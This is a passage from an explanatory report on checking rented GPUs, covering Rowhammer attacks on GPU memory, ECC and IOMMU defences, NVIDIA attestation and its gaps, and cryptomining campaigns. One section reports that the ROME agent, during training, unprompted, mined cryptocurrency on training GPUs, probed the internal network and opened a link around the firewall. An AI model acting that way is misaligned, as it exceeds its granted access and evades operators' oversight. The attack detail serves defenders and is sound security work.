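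GDDRHammer and GeForge both work only when the IOMMU is off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is off, wrongly implying that turning it off hinders the attack.

Turning the IOMMU on does not stop the third attack. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of the GPU's memory on an A6000, then used the GPU to corrupt data that the NVIDIA driver accepts from it without checking. Because the driver runs with full privileges on the server, this gave them root. They also copied secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory, and cut the accuracy of some AI models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a shared NVIDIA library.

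GPUBreach leaves the VBIOS and GSP firmware files unchanged, so a firmware report could match the vendor's list while an attacker controlled the server. None of the Rowhammer papers goes on to rewrite firmware, but anyone with root can try.

The impact of this kind of attack depends on how the GPU is rented. In a container on a shared or marketplace host, the attack would give the tenant root access to the server, which the tenant is not supposed to have. When a tenant rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU, the driver runs inside that virtual machine, so the same attack should yield only the root access the tenant already has. The researchers did not test that arrangement. Their experiments used GPUs connected directly to the host, as in a workstation or a containerised cloud server.

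### What error correction does and does not stop

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair mistakes. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised turning it on, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the workstation and data-centre families the advice covered, from Volta to Blackwell. Turning on ECC protected against the GPU attacks described above.

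Many rented cards run with error-correcting code (ECC) off. Hu and colleagues note that GPUs with GDDR6, the memory on most workstation cards of these generations, leave ECC off by default. ECC can slow a card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. GPUBreach reports that two unnamed cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

A newer attack weakens this advice. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Ampere workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, up to 500 times as many as GDDRHammer. The complete attack, from the first search for weak memory to root access, took about a minute on every card.

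With this many errors, several sometimes land close together. NVIDIA does not publish its ECC design, but the experiments suggest that one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one wrong bit in such a group, and can detect two but not repair them. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and reports the error as repaired.

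The team tested this on an A6000 with ECC on. Across four sections of memory, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. Both kinds of error gave the attacker root access. The silent corruption worked even with the IOMMU on, while the uncorrectable errors worked only with it off and left the attacker about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped every program on the GPU.

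ECC still provides considerable protection. The preparation took about four days on the A6000 with ECC on, compared with about a minute with it off, and the one route that also defeats the IOMMU relied on a single event. ECC may protect the A5000, the most vulnerable card, less well. In tests with ECC off, the A5000 produced both of the triple flips that the team found across the four cards. The team estimates that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes with ECC on, but their cloud provider did not let them turn ECC on to test this.

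The experiment with ECC enabled used one A6000, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes too far in claiming that the attack gives root on four cards with ECC enabled.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Furthest result | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | RTX A6000 | A less accurate AI model | None |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | Full access to the server's main memory | None |
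| GeForge, 2026 | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Control of the server | None |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | RTX A6000 | Root on the server | IOMMU |
| GPUThor, 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Root on the server | ECC and IOMMU, on one A6000 |

In August 2026, NVIDIA published new guidance, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools research computers, summarises as advice to use ECC and the IOMMU together and to choose data-centre cards where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. According to The Next Web, the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026, so providers with any of the four affected cards have a few weeks to check their settings.

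### Cards with HBM memory

Most large AI models run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the GPU chip in the same package. Nobody in this line of research has caused Rowhammer bit flips on such a card. *GPUHammer* found none on an A100, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30. In May 2026, *GPUBreach* described server cards with HBM as having no demonstrated attacks. None of these tests included the H100, H200 or B200.

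That is reassuring but doesn't prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, the type of memory on the A30, and suggest that flipping bits on the cards that showed no flips may require more elaborate attacks. NVIDIA's 2025 notice also recommends ECC on its HBM cards. Newer memory types correct some errors inside the memory chip, though researchers have defeated this protection in ordinary computer memory.

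GPUThor found no bit flips on the A10, L4 or L40, or on the Ada generation of workstation cards, even though they all use GDDR6, the same type of memory as the A6000. It also found none on the RTX 4090, which uses the related GDDR6X. A tenant who can choose between an A6000 and one of these cards for sensitive work has a reason to avoid the A6000, though a later attack may succeed on the others.

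### Signs of an attempt

ECC also helps reveal attacks, because the GPU counts each error it corrects and any user can read that count with nvidia-smi. A sudden rise in the count is the earliest sign of an attack. An uncorrectable error is much harder to miss, because the driver writes it to the system log, all programs on the GPU stop, and the card needs a reset before anyone can use it again.

Each uncorrectable error also makes the GPU retire the affected row of memory and use a spare after the next reset. Each section of memory has eight spares. On the A6000 in the GPUThor test, the ninth error came within 18 hours and set a flag that marks the card as defective and eligible for replacement. These retirements are normally permanent, so a new tenant can check for them on the first day. A card with many retired rows is either failing or may have been attacked by an earlier tenant.

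Ordinary faults cause the same symptoms as an attack, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how often monitoring would catch an attack or raise a false alarm. To help distinguish them, the provider can move the suspicious job to another card of the same model. An attack becomes more likely if the job also causes errors on the new card, and a fault becomes more likely if the errors continue on the original card without it. The test is imperfect because cards of the same model differ in how easily their bits flip.

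Several gaps remain:

- With ECC off there are no error counts at all, and an attack that takes about a minute may cause no crash.
- The count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising, so a steady high number is no comfort.
- A silent corruption retires no memory, because the GPU records it as a successful repair.
- In a container, the tenant reads all of these figures through the provider's driver.

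The four-day preparation on the A6000 was also designed to avoid uncorrectable errors. A provider that waits for crashes could miss it, so providers should save each card's corrected-error count every few minutes, along with the name of the tenant using the card.

### The dispute over backdoors in NVIDIA's chips

The signature checks above cannot protect against NVIDIA itself, which can sign any firmware it likes. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" security risks in its H20 GPU and to hand over supporting documents. The H20 is a data-centre GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export rules.

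The regulator based its case on statements from the United States. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported AI chips to include tracking functions, and said that US experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The lawmakers' proposal concerned future chips, so it is not evidence that current chips have these functions. The regulator published no altered firmware, no record of suspicious network traffic and no test of an H20.

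NVIDIA denied the allegation. In a post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that a built-in control would be a weakness hackers could exploit, and that governments should not ask for one. This is a reasonable argument about NVIDIA's interests, but the company did not provide an independent examination of the chip either, and the allegation remains unproven.

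A tenant can't use attestation to rule out a backdoor that NVIDIA installed, because the backdoor would carry NVIDIA's signature and match its list of approved firmware. Network records are more useful, because a remote shutdown needs an incoming command and a tracking function has to send a message out. A provider can therefore cut a server off from the internet and log whatever it still tries to send. This would not expose a function triggered by a particular date or pattern of data. Finding one would require examining the chip and its firmware in detail, and NVIDIA has published neither the chip's design nor the full source code.

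## Verifying firmware by attestation

On recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, a tenant can use a signed report to check the firmware without relying on the provider's claims. The report may pass through the provider's machines, but any edit invalidates the signature.

NVIDIA built this attestation procedure for confidential computing. Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced most of the steps below by intercepting calls to NVIDIA's verification software and driver on an H100 server (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

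### The procedure step by step

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* uses one of 32 bytes. The GPU has to include it in the report it signs, which rules out a replay of an old report from before someone altered the firmware. This works only if the person who needs the answer picks the number.
2. The verifier asks for a report. The request goes from NVML to the driver, and from the driver to the GPU over SPDM, an industry protocol with which devices prove their identity. This step rules out nothing by itself. A tampered driver can drop the request or return rubbish, but it cannot sign a false report.
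3. The GPU signs the report. At start-up the GPU mixes the secret key from its manufacture with measurements of its early firmware to make a second key, and it signs the report with the second key. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of one component or setting, and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The signature rules out changes to the report on its way to the verifier.
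4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which links the key that signed the report to the identity of the chip and from there to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies three, including NVIDIA's root certificate at the top. The verifier throws away that root certificate and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. This rules out an imitation GPU, such as a cheaper card whose owner has changed the name that nvidia-smi displays.
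5. The verifier asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether each certificate is still good. This catches a certificate that was once genuine but that NVIDIA has withdrawn. The answer has its own nonce and signature, so nobody can replay an old "good".
6. The verifier fetches two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are NVIDIA's lists of approved values, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version named in the report. Each RIM has its own signature and certificates, which the verifier checks against another root certificate that it already holds. This rules out a forged list of approved values.
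7. The verifier compares the measurements with the RIMs. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. This is the step that detects altered firmware, and the earlier ones make its result worth trusting.
8. The verifier reports the result, and the tenant decides whether to put the GPU into its "ready" state and start work.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the GPU as releasing its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. But according to Google Cloud, the tenant sets the ready state after each reboot with one nvidia-smi command. The ready state therefore doesn't prove that the checks succeeded, so a start-up script should run the command only after they do.

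It is unclear which of the GPU's internal processors signs the report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents name another. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are in the trusted part of the chip.

### Reading the result

The verifier returns a set of named results called claims. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims for each GPU, plus an overall result. A tenant should check a few of these claims as well as the overall result.

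| Claim | Value to expect | What another value means |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | True | The report may be old, or may answer someone else's request |
| Status of the report's certificates | Valid | NVIDIA does not vouch for this device, or no longer does |
| Measurement result ("measres") | Success | At least one measurement differs from NVIDIA's list |
| Secure boot ("secboot") | True | The GPU started without the usual signature checks |
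| Debug status ("dbgstat") | Disabled | Debugging facilities are open, which production work does not need |
| Device identity ("ueid") | Same as last time | The tenant now has a different GPU |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | On the tenant's own list | The firmware may be genuine but out of date |

An old firmware release with known flaws can still match, because the verifier picks the RIM for whatever version the GPU reports. An H100 server with the VBIOS flaw described above could pass for as long as NVIDIA accepts the old version. NVIDIA can put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result, but a tenant should still compare the reported version with NVIDIA's security bulletins.

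The device identity does what the topology certificate was meant to do by timing memory reads. Two GPUs of the same model have different identities, and the report is signed, so a tenant who records the identity on the first day can recognise a swap later. The model claim is less precise. Intel's (2026) sample result for its verification service gives the chip name, "GB100", rather than a product name such as B200. A tenant may therefore still need speed tests to tell apart two products built on the same chip.

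A tenant should check the claims on a known good machine before writing rules that depend on them. NVIDIA's definition of the architecture check allows only the Ampere and Hopper generations, but two GPUs of the later Blackwell generation pass it in the same Intel sample. The definition is probably out of date, and a rule based on it alone could reject good machines.

### Choosing who checks the report

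The tenant's machine can collect the evidence and send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed result. Alternatively, the tenant can run a local verifier, a program that makes the same comparisons on a computer the tenant chooses. NVIDIA labels the remote service its most secure option in the page title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

Both options depend on NVIDIA. Intel explains that its own local verifier still needs NVIDIA's RIMs and certificate status responses, and that only the comparison happens locally. If the verifier runs on the rented machine, an intruder who controls that machine can change the verdict before the tenant reads it. Google's tool can save the evidence to a file for separate verification, so the tenant can choose the nonce on a laptop, collect the report on the rented machine and verify it on the laptop.

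The remote service has drawbacks for privacy and availability. NVIDIA says it collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies the GPU, so a regulator that uses the service reveals to NVIDIA which machine it is inspecting. If NRAS is slow or unreachable, Intel's service returns an error and no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. The tenant should treat either problem as a missing answer and try again.

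Whether to attest the GPU alone or together with the CPU matters more than which verifier to use. A GPU report proves that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered the challenge, but not that this GPU is doing the tenant's work. A dishonest provider could run the tenant's virtual machine on ordinary hardware, where the provider can read everything, and pass the challenge to a genuine H100 in another rack. That H100 would sign a fresh report, and every check would succeed.

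The CPU can close this gap. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the provider's software can't read. The CPU signs its own report, often called a quote, on what the virtual machine contained when it started. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU and uses it to derive all the encryption keys for their traffic. If the quote shows the right virtual machine, and that machine contains a genuine driver, the tenant's data can reach only the GPU that the driver is communicating with.

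Intel's preferred method is to check the CPU and GPU together, and it says that the GPU alone is not a complete protected environment. Its service verifies the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and returns both results in one signed token that covers up to eight GPUs.

Tenants should also check who signs the CPU-side evidence. On Google Cloud, one kind of report comes from a software security module that Google manages. These reports cover the boot loader and kernel. They help detect tampering by an intruder, but give only weak assurance that Google itself hasn't tampered with the system. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the tenant can also request a report signed by AMD's or Intel's hardware.

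### Supported GPUs, modes and versions

Support for attestation depends on the GPU, its VBIOS, the driver and how the provider assigns GPUs to virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give the minimum versions for assigning one GPU to each confidential virtual machine with a 580-series driver. Eight-GPU servers of the H100 generation have a separate mode, Protected PCIe, that assigns all the GPUs to one virtual machine.

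| GPU and arrangement | Minimum version | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, one GPU per virtual machine | Server firmware 1.8.0 (VBIOS 96.00.D9.00.xx) | NVIDIA does not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier |
| H20, one GPU per virtual machine | VBIOS 96.00.D0.00.06 | Designed for the Chinese market |
| H800, one GPU per virtual machine | VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.02 | Has its own VBIOS numbering, so don't compare it with the H100's |
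| Eight H100-generation GPUs, Protected PCIe | VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01, driver 570, CUDA 12.8 | No encryption on the links between GPUs |
| B200, one or several GPUs | In NVIDIA's compatibility matrix | Encrypts the links between GPUs |

For the single-GPU arrangement, the provider also needs Linux kernel 6.11 or later on AMD processors, or a modified 6.12 kernel on Intel processors. The minimum versions change over time. Gu and colleagues ran confidential mode on an H100 with VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01, which is older than the version NVIDIA now requires.

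For Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA advises using server firmware 1.7.0. Version 1.6.0 fixed the VBIOS flaw described above, but it can make a GPU drop out of the server during start-up. This mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted to gain speed, so the provider could in principle read or change that data even if attestation passes. On Blackwell servers, the GPUs encrypt this traffic too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

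A tenant can check much less outside confidential mode. Intel's C client, for example, requires the mode to be on and returns an error if any GPU in the server is unsupported. A provider may be able to get a signed report through the BMC on boards with the external security chip mentioned earlier, but the tenant usually has only a version number from the driver.

The VBIOS version is still worth looking up in NVIDIA's RIM service, which accepts public queries, as an IETF wiki demonstrates. The service lists reference values for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, the switches between GPUs and the ConnectX-7 network card. A VBIOS version missing from the list may be new, unsupported or altered. A listed version is only weak evidence that the firmware is genuine, because the version number comes through the driver.

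The network card can sign measurements of its own firmware too. The wiki's example for one ConnectX-7 version has five values, and the first is undocumented. Somebody with direct access to the card could compare its measurements with these values whether or not the GPU is in confidential mode. On a rented virtual machine, direct access generally belongs to the provider.

AMD's offering is clearest on the CPU side, where SEV-SNP can protect a virtual machine that uses an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's verifier and RIMs cannot verify AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD is also developing SEV-TIO, which lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device and give it direct access to protected memory. SEV-TIO uses industry protocols, so it could work with any maker's GPU that implements them. Someone renting an AMD GPU today should ask the provider whether the card can sign a report and who publishes the values to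 compare it with. If the provider cannot answer both questions, the tenant has to rely on behavioural tests and contract terms.

### A mismatch at index 9

Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines can combine Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, the setup that CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluates. Google Cloud lists a known issue in which GPU attestation on its service may fail with a mismatched measurement at index 9. Google says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. Its workaround is to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the machine does not help.

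Suppose a tenant's H100 passes the check on Monday, then fails at index 9 on Tuesday after the tenant reboots the virtual machine to install an update. The nonce matches and the signature and certificates are valid, so a genuine GPU signed a fresh report, but one value in the report is not on NVIDIA's list. Altered firmware would produce this result, and so would a healthy GPU that the reboot left in an unusual state.

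The failed record does not show whether the firmware code was changed. The RIM files label the records only by number, so the tenant cannot tell what record 9 describes. NVIDIA says the measurements cover firmware, hardware settings, the hardware's state at start-up and states that change during operation. Some of these could change even if the code did not.

The workaround of fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine is a better test, because it should clear a leftover state but would not remove an alteration to the VBIOS. The cloud provider may restart the machine on a different server, so before stopping it the tenant should save the failed report, the nonce, the version numbers and the GPU's identity.

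If the check then passes on the same GPU, a fault is the much more likely explanation. If it passes on a different GPU, the tenant can keep working but has learned nothing more about the first one, and should send the saved report to Google. If the same GPU fails again, the known issue no longer explains the result well, and the tenant should keep sensitive data off the machine.

Configuring the verifier to ignore index 9 would be a mistake, because a real alteration could show up in the same record and be mistaken for the known issue. An attacker can also read Google's notice and could exploit this.

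### Telling other faults from tampering

Most kinds of attestation failure have an ordinary explanation. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a user on NVIDIA's forum pointed to an H200 whose VBIOS version had no file in the RIM service, although the service listed another H200 version. That card could not pass attestation even if its firmware was sound. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes this kind of failure and advises users not to run a version that keeps failing, and to report it to NVIDIA and the machine's owner.

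| What fails | Ordinary explanation | What would point to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No RIM exists for the version | The version is very new or unsupported | Identical servers from the same provider report a different, listed version |
| The RIM is damaged or missing | A failed download or a gap in the service | The same RIM downloads correctly on another network |
| No answer from NVIDIA | An outage, or a delay that outlasted the nonce | The requests fail from one machine only, day after day |
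| The nonce does not match | Software has mixed up two requests | New requests keep bringing back the same old report |
| The signature or certificate chain is invalid | The report was damaged on the way | The failure persists, so the device may not be genuine |
| A certificate is revoked or on hold | NVIDIA has withdrawn a firmware version | The revoked certificate belongs to this particular device |
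| A measurement differs | A known bug or an unusual state | The same GPU fails after a full restart while identical machines pass |
| Debugging is on or secure boot is off | Somebody set up the machine for development | The provider can't explain the setting |

When a check fails, the easiest first step is to repeat it with a new nonce. The tenant can then verify the saved evidence on another computer, to tell a faulty verifier from a faulty GPU, and after that rent a second machine of the same type. A failure on every machine suggests a bug or an unsupported version, though it could also mean that the provider altered the whole fleet. A failure on only one machine is more suspicious. In either case, the tenant should withhold secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, until the check passes.

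### What a pass leaves open

Attestation does not measure the kernel driver, even though one of the two RIMs is called the driver RIM. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified version of the driver. A reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

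The driver's integrity matters because the driver holds the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU. A modified driver could leak them even while the GPU correctly reports that its own firmware is intact. Google recommends turning on Secure Boot, which makes the virtual machine load only signed drivers. A remote verifier can get stronger evidence from the CPU's quote, provided that the measured virtual machine image includes the driver or a mechanism that checks it. The forum user suggested two such mechanisms built into Linux, IMA and dm-verity.

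The GPU's report also does not cover the BMC, so a change like the one Eclypsium left on a rented server would not affect it. Neither would altered firmware in a power supply or a solid-state drive. The BMC's omission matters a good deal in ordinary mode, but less in confidential mode, which is designed to protect data even from someone who controls the BMC. In both modes, an attacker who controls the BMC can still switch the server off, because confidential computing is not designed to keep a machine running.

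A pass also gives no information about the workload. The CPU's evidence can cover it if the tenant cooperates. Intel TDX leaves one measurement register free for the tenant to fill with hashes of the programs it starts, so a tenant could show an outside verifier which program it launched in that virtual machine. This would not show whether anything else ran on the provider's other GPUs (see "Detecting undeclared AI training and other hidden workloads").

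An attestation report describes the GPU only at the time of the check. Even a later report would not reveal an attack that, like GPUBreach, leaves the firmware unchanged. The software around the GPU can also change. Google notes that the host can update the firmware of AMD's security processor at any time. The tenant should repeat the check after every reboot, driver update or move to another server, and on a schedule in between. Each check narrows the period in which a change could go unnoticed, but can't rule out a change made and reversed between two checks.

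### Weaknesses in the design itself

Attestation can show that a GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA intended, but not whether the design is sound. Gu and colleagues examined the design by following data between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The two exchange data through ordinary memory that the provider can read, so everything they put there must be encrypted or signed. The team found six kinds of traffic and tested what each one exposed.

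The traffic's contents were generally protected, but often not the metadata around them. When the driver sends a command to the GPU's management processor, it encrypts the command but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data unencrypted. A hostile provider could track commands' progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them by changing the pointers that mark the next one. To decode this traffic, the team extracted the names of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer software.

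Timing was a weaker leak. The team recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the management processor over the life of one virtual machine. Small transfers all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so an observer could learn something about a transfer's size from how long it took.

The team also found that a provider could tamper with the signal that GPU memory has been wiped after use, because that signal has no protection. The provider cannot alter the order to wipe, which the driver signs. The team suggested encrypting the bookkeeping and evening out the timing, and reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

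The team found leaks and possible manipulations, but did not steal a tenant's data or forge a GPU report. It tested one H100 at a time on one server, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA has since changed some details, such as the keys used for memory wiping. More importantly, the team could not see inside the CUDA software that moves models and data, because NVIDIA does not publish the source code. The paper offers reasoned speculation about how the protection should work for that route, which carries what most tenants care about.

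Attestation would not reveal any of these weaknesses, because every affected GPU runs exactly the firmware NVIDIA released. The team also asked NVIDIA to explain what the registers that remain readable in confidential mode do, and why GPU management needs them.

### When the provider is the suspect

The provider has physical access to the server, which an earlier tenant or a remote intruder lacks. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated *TEE.fail*, an attack that relies on such access. They fitted a device between the processor and its memory modules to watch the encrypted data passing between them. A regularity in the encryption let them work out some of the contents and, from these, recover the secret keys with which Intel CPUs sign their quotes.

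The attacked machines were fully up to date and had a trusted status. With a stolen key, the team could sign a false quote that looked genuine. It then ran GPU work outside any protected environment while passing the attestation checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. The weak point was the CPU, whose quote is supposed to tie the GPU's report to the tenant's virtual machine. If the dishonest provider described above can forge that quote, it can send the challenge to a genuine GPU and run the tenant's work on any hardware it chooses.

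Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends earlier work to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and that Intel still does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and states that AMD plans no mitigations.

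The vendors' position is consistent, since they had excluded such attacks before. But the exclusion fits badly with confidential computing as it is often understood, as protection from the company that owns the machine. That company has physical access to the server and can take its time attaching a device, which the tenant has no way to see. For a tenant who fears a hostile provider, a combined CPU and GPU report makes cheating harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

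A provider may not always need physical access to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Using software alone, a malicious cloud host could read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine on AMD's EPYC processors and forge its attestation reports. An AMD bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, appears to concern the same flaw and describes a missing check in the security processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products. AMD has released or plans to release fixes for these products.

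Unlike TEE.fail, a flaw of this kind can be fixed with an update. The tenant should therefore check the firmware version in the CPU's report as carefully as the one in the GPU's, and reject versions older than the fix. The provider controls this firmware, unlike the GPU's VBIOS, so the tenant has to ask the provider to update it.

How far a tenant can trust a passing attestation depends on who might have tampered with the machine. A valid GPU report is strong evidence that a previous tenant has not left an altered VBIOS, because that person no longer has access to the machine and never had NVIDIA's signing key. A rogue administrator with remote access but no way into the data hall is harder to rule out, and the tenant needs the combined report with current firmware on both sides. If the owner might open the server, the tenant needs evidence from outside it, such as an audit of the data centre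 or a power reading the owner does not control. This matters most on marketplace hosts, where one person may own the server, administer it and have physical access to it.

Both the tenant and the provider may want to mislead an outside verifier, so the verifier should choose the nonce itself, check the reports on its own computer and compare the device identities with a list that the provider has committed to in advance. These checks can show that each GPU on the list exists and answered the challenge with approved firmware, but they cannot reveal a GPU that the provider left off the list, since a GPU produces no report unless someone challenges it.

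## Detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining

A GPU can pass attestation while running an unauthorised miner, so detecting the miner requires other evidence, most of which is easier to collect than a signed attestation report.

To mine a cryptocurrency, a computer guesses repeatedly at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the currency's network pays for correct answers. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out the work, collects the results and shares the income. A mining program therefore keeps a processor busy and usually stays in contact with a pool, and a defender can look for either sign.

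### How miners get in

In 2025 attackers took over clusters of AI servers through Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI jobs across many machines. Ray's developers intend it for closed networks, so its dashboard accepts jobs without a login, but some owners connect the dashboard to the internet anyway. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers submitted a job and then used Ray's scheduling to run it on every machine in the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, found signs that the campaign began as early as September 2024.

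The attackers installed XMRig, an open-source mining program, and connected it to a pool for Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can mine efficiently. They also looked for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, particularly A100s. In one case, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation. Lumelsky and Elbaz take this as the sign of a hidden miner, but do not name the coin it was mining. They also report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. This is the number of servers that anyone can reach, including some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, rather than the number infected.

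Oligo found the campaign while reviewing its customers' Ray installations, none of which the attackers had hit. Much of the evidence came from Ray's job history, where the attackers' commands and error messages were still visible.

A campaign against ComfyUI, a graphical program for generating images with AI, worked in a similar way. Some ComfyUI add-ons run any Python code a user sends them, so if a server has no login, anyone on the internet can run code on it. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports more than 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers, excluding decoys. Censys, a company that scans the internet, discovered the campaign in March 2026 when its systems flagged a publicly accessible directory on a hosting company's server, where the attacker's tools accumulated over the following days.

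One of the files was a log of the attacker's scanning. In a single pass over about 6,400 addresses, the scanner found 624 live ComfyUI servers, confirmed 214 as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful break-ins. The true number of break-ins may be lower, because the log is the attacker's own and the scanner ran into many decoys. The malware mined Monero on the CPU with XMRig and Conflux on the GPU with lolMiner. It also turned each server into a relay for other people's internet traffic.

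PoeLLM has the largest confirmed number of victims. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), it has infected a total of more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* (2026) reports peaks of more than 800 active machines in a day. Most victims appear to have run outdated versions of AI tools such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and Ollama, which runs models locally. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a code-hosting program.

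The PoeLLM malware installs two miners, XMRig and Iron, and connects them to the Kryptex pool. Help Net Security does not separate CPU from GPU mining, but many of the victims probably had no GPU, since a PDF converter has little use for one. Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at network company Lumen, found the malware in June 2026 while investigating a flaw in an unrelated product. A compromised machine contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning the internet for new victims.

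A mining campaign on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in late 2025 used stolen credentials for customers' accounts. An attacker with such credentials can start new CPU or GPU servers in the victim's name, within the account's limits, so the victim's existing machines may show nothing unusual.

### An AI agent that mined during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the language model ROME, describes mining that no intruder had set up. ROME came from a project linked to Alibaba, and its developers were training it as an agent that could run code and use software tools by itself. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the training servers, which were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

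The team first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in. But the alarms recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the commands responsible. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened a connection to an outside computer through which someone could have bypassed the firewall.

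The agent's instructions did not include mining cryptocurrency. The report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try many actions and reinforcing those that score well. It omits the name of the coin and the amount mined, so outsiders cannot check the account in detail.

The account, the servers and the training job were all legitimate, so a bill, a list of machines or a list of jobs would have shown nothing wrong. The developers say that the training curves gave no warning either; the warning came from the network log. Where AI agents can run code on rented GPUs, mining traffic may come from an agent rather than an outside intruder.

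### Bills, quotas and new machines

A billing alert takes minutes to set up and can catch an intruder who rents extra GPUs on the victim's account, but it works less well on large accounts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the average price customers were paying in mid-October. At that price, an eight-GPU server costs about $526 a day. If the victim normally spends $20,000 a day, the extra server adds 2.6%, and an alert set at 10% will not trigger. Separate alerts for each region and type of machine work better, because a region where the customer has never rented a GPU normally has no GPU charges.

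Billing alerts miss any miner on a server that the customer already rents at a fixed hourly price. They can also be slow. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Google's researchers, who say that cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources gradually, while stolen access to AI models can produce large charges within hours (see "Detecting undeclared AI training and other hidden workloads"). Most false alarms will come from new projects, price changes and servers that a colleague forgot to switch off.

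A quota caps the number of GPUs an account can rent, which limits the damage before anyone reads an alert. A tenant can set it just above normal use. A refused request is also a useful warning, though it may only mean that a legitimate project has grown.

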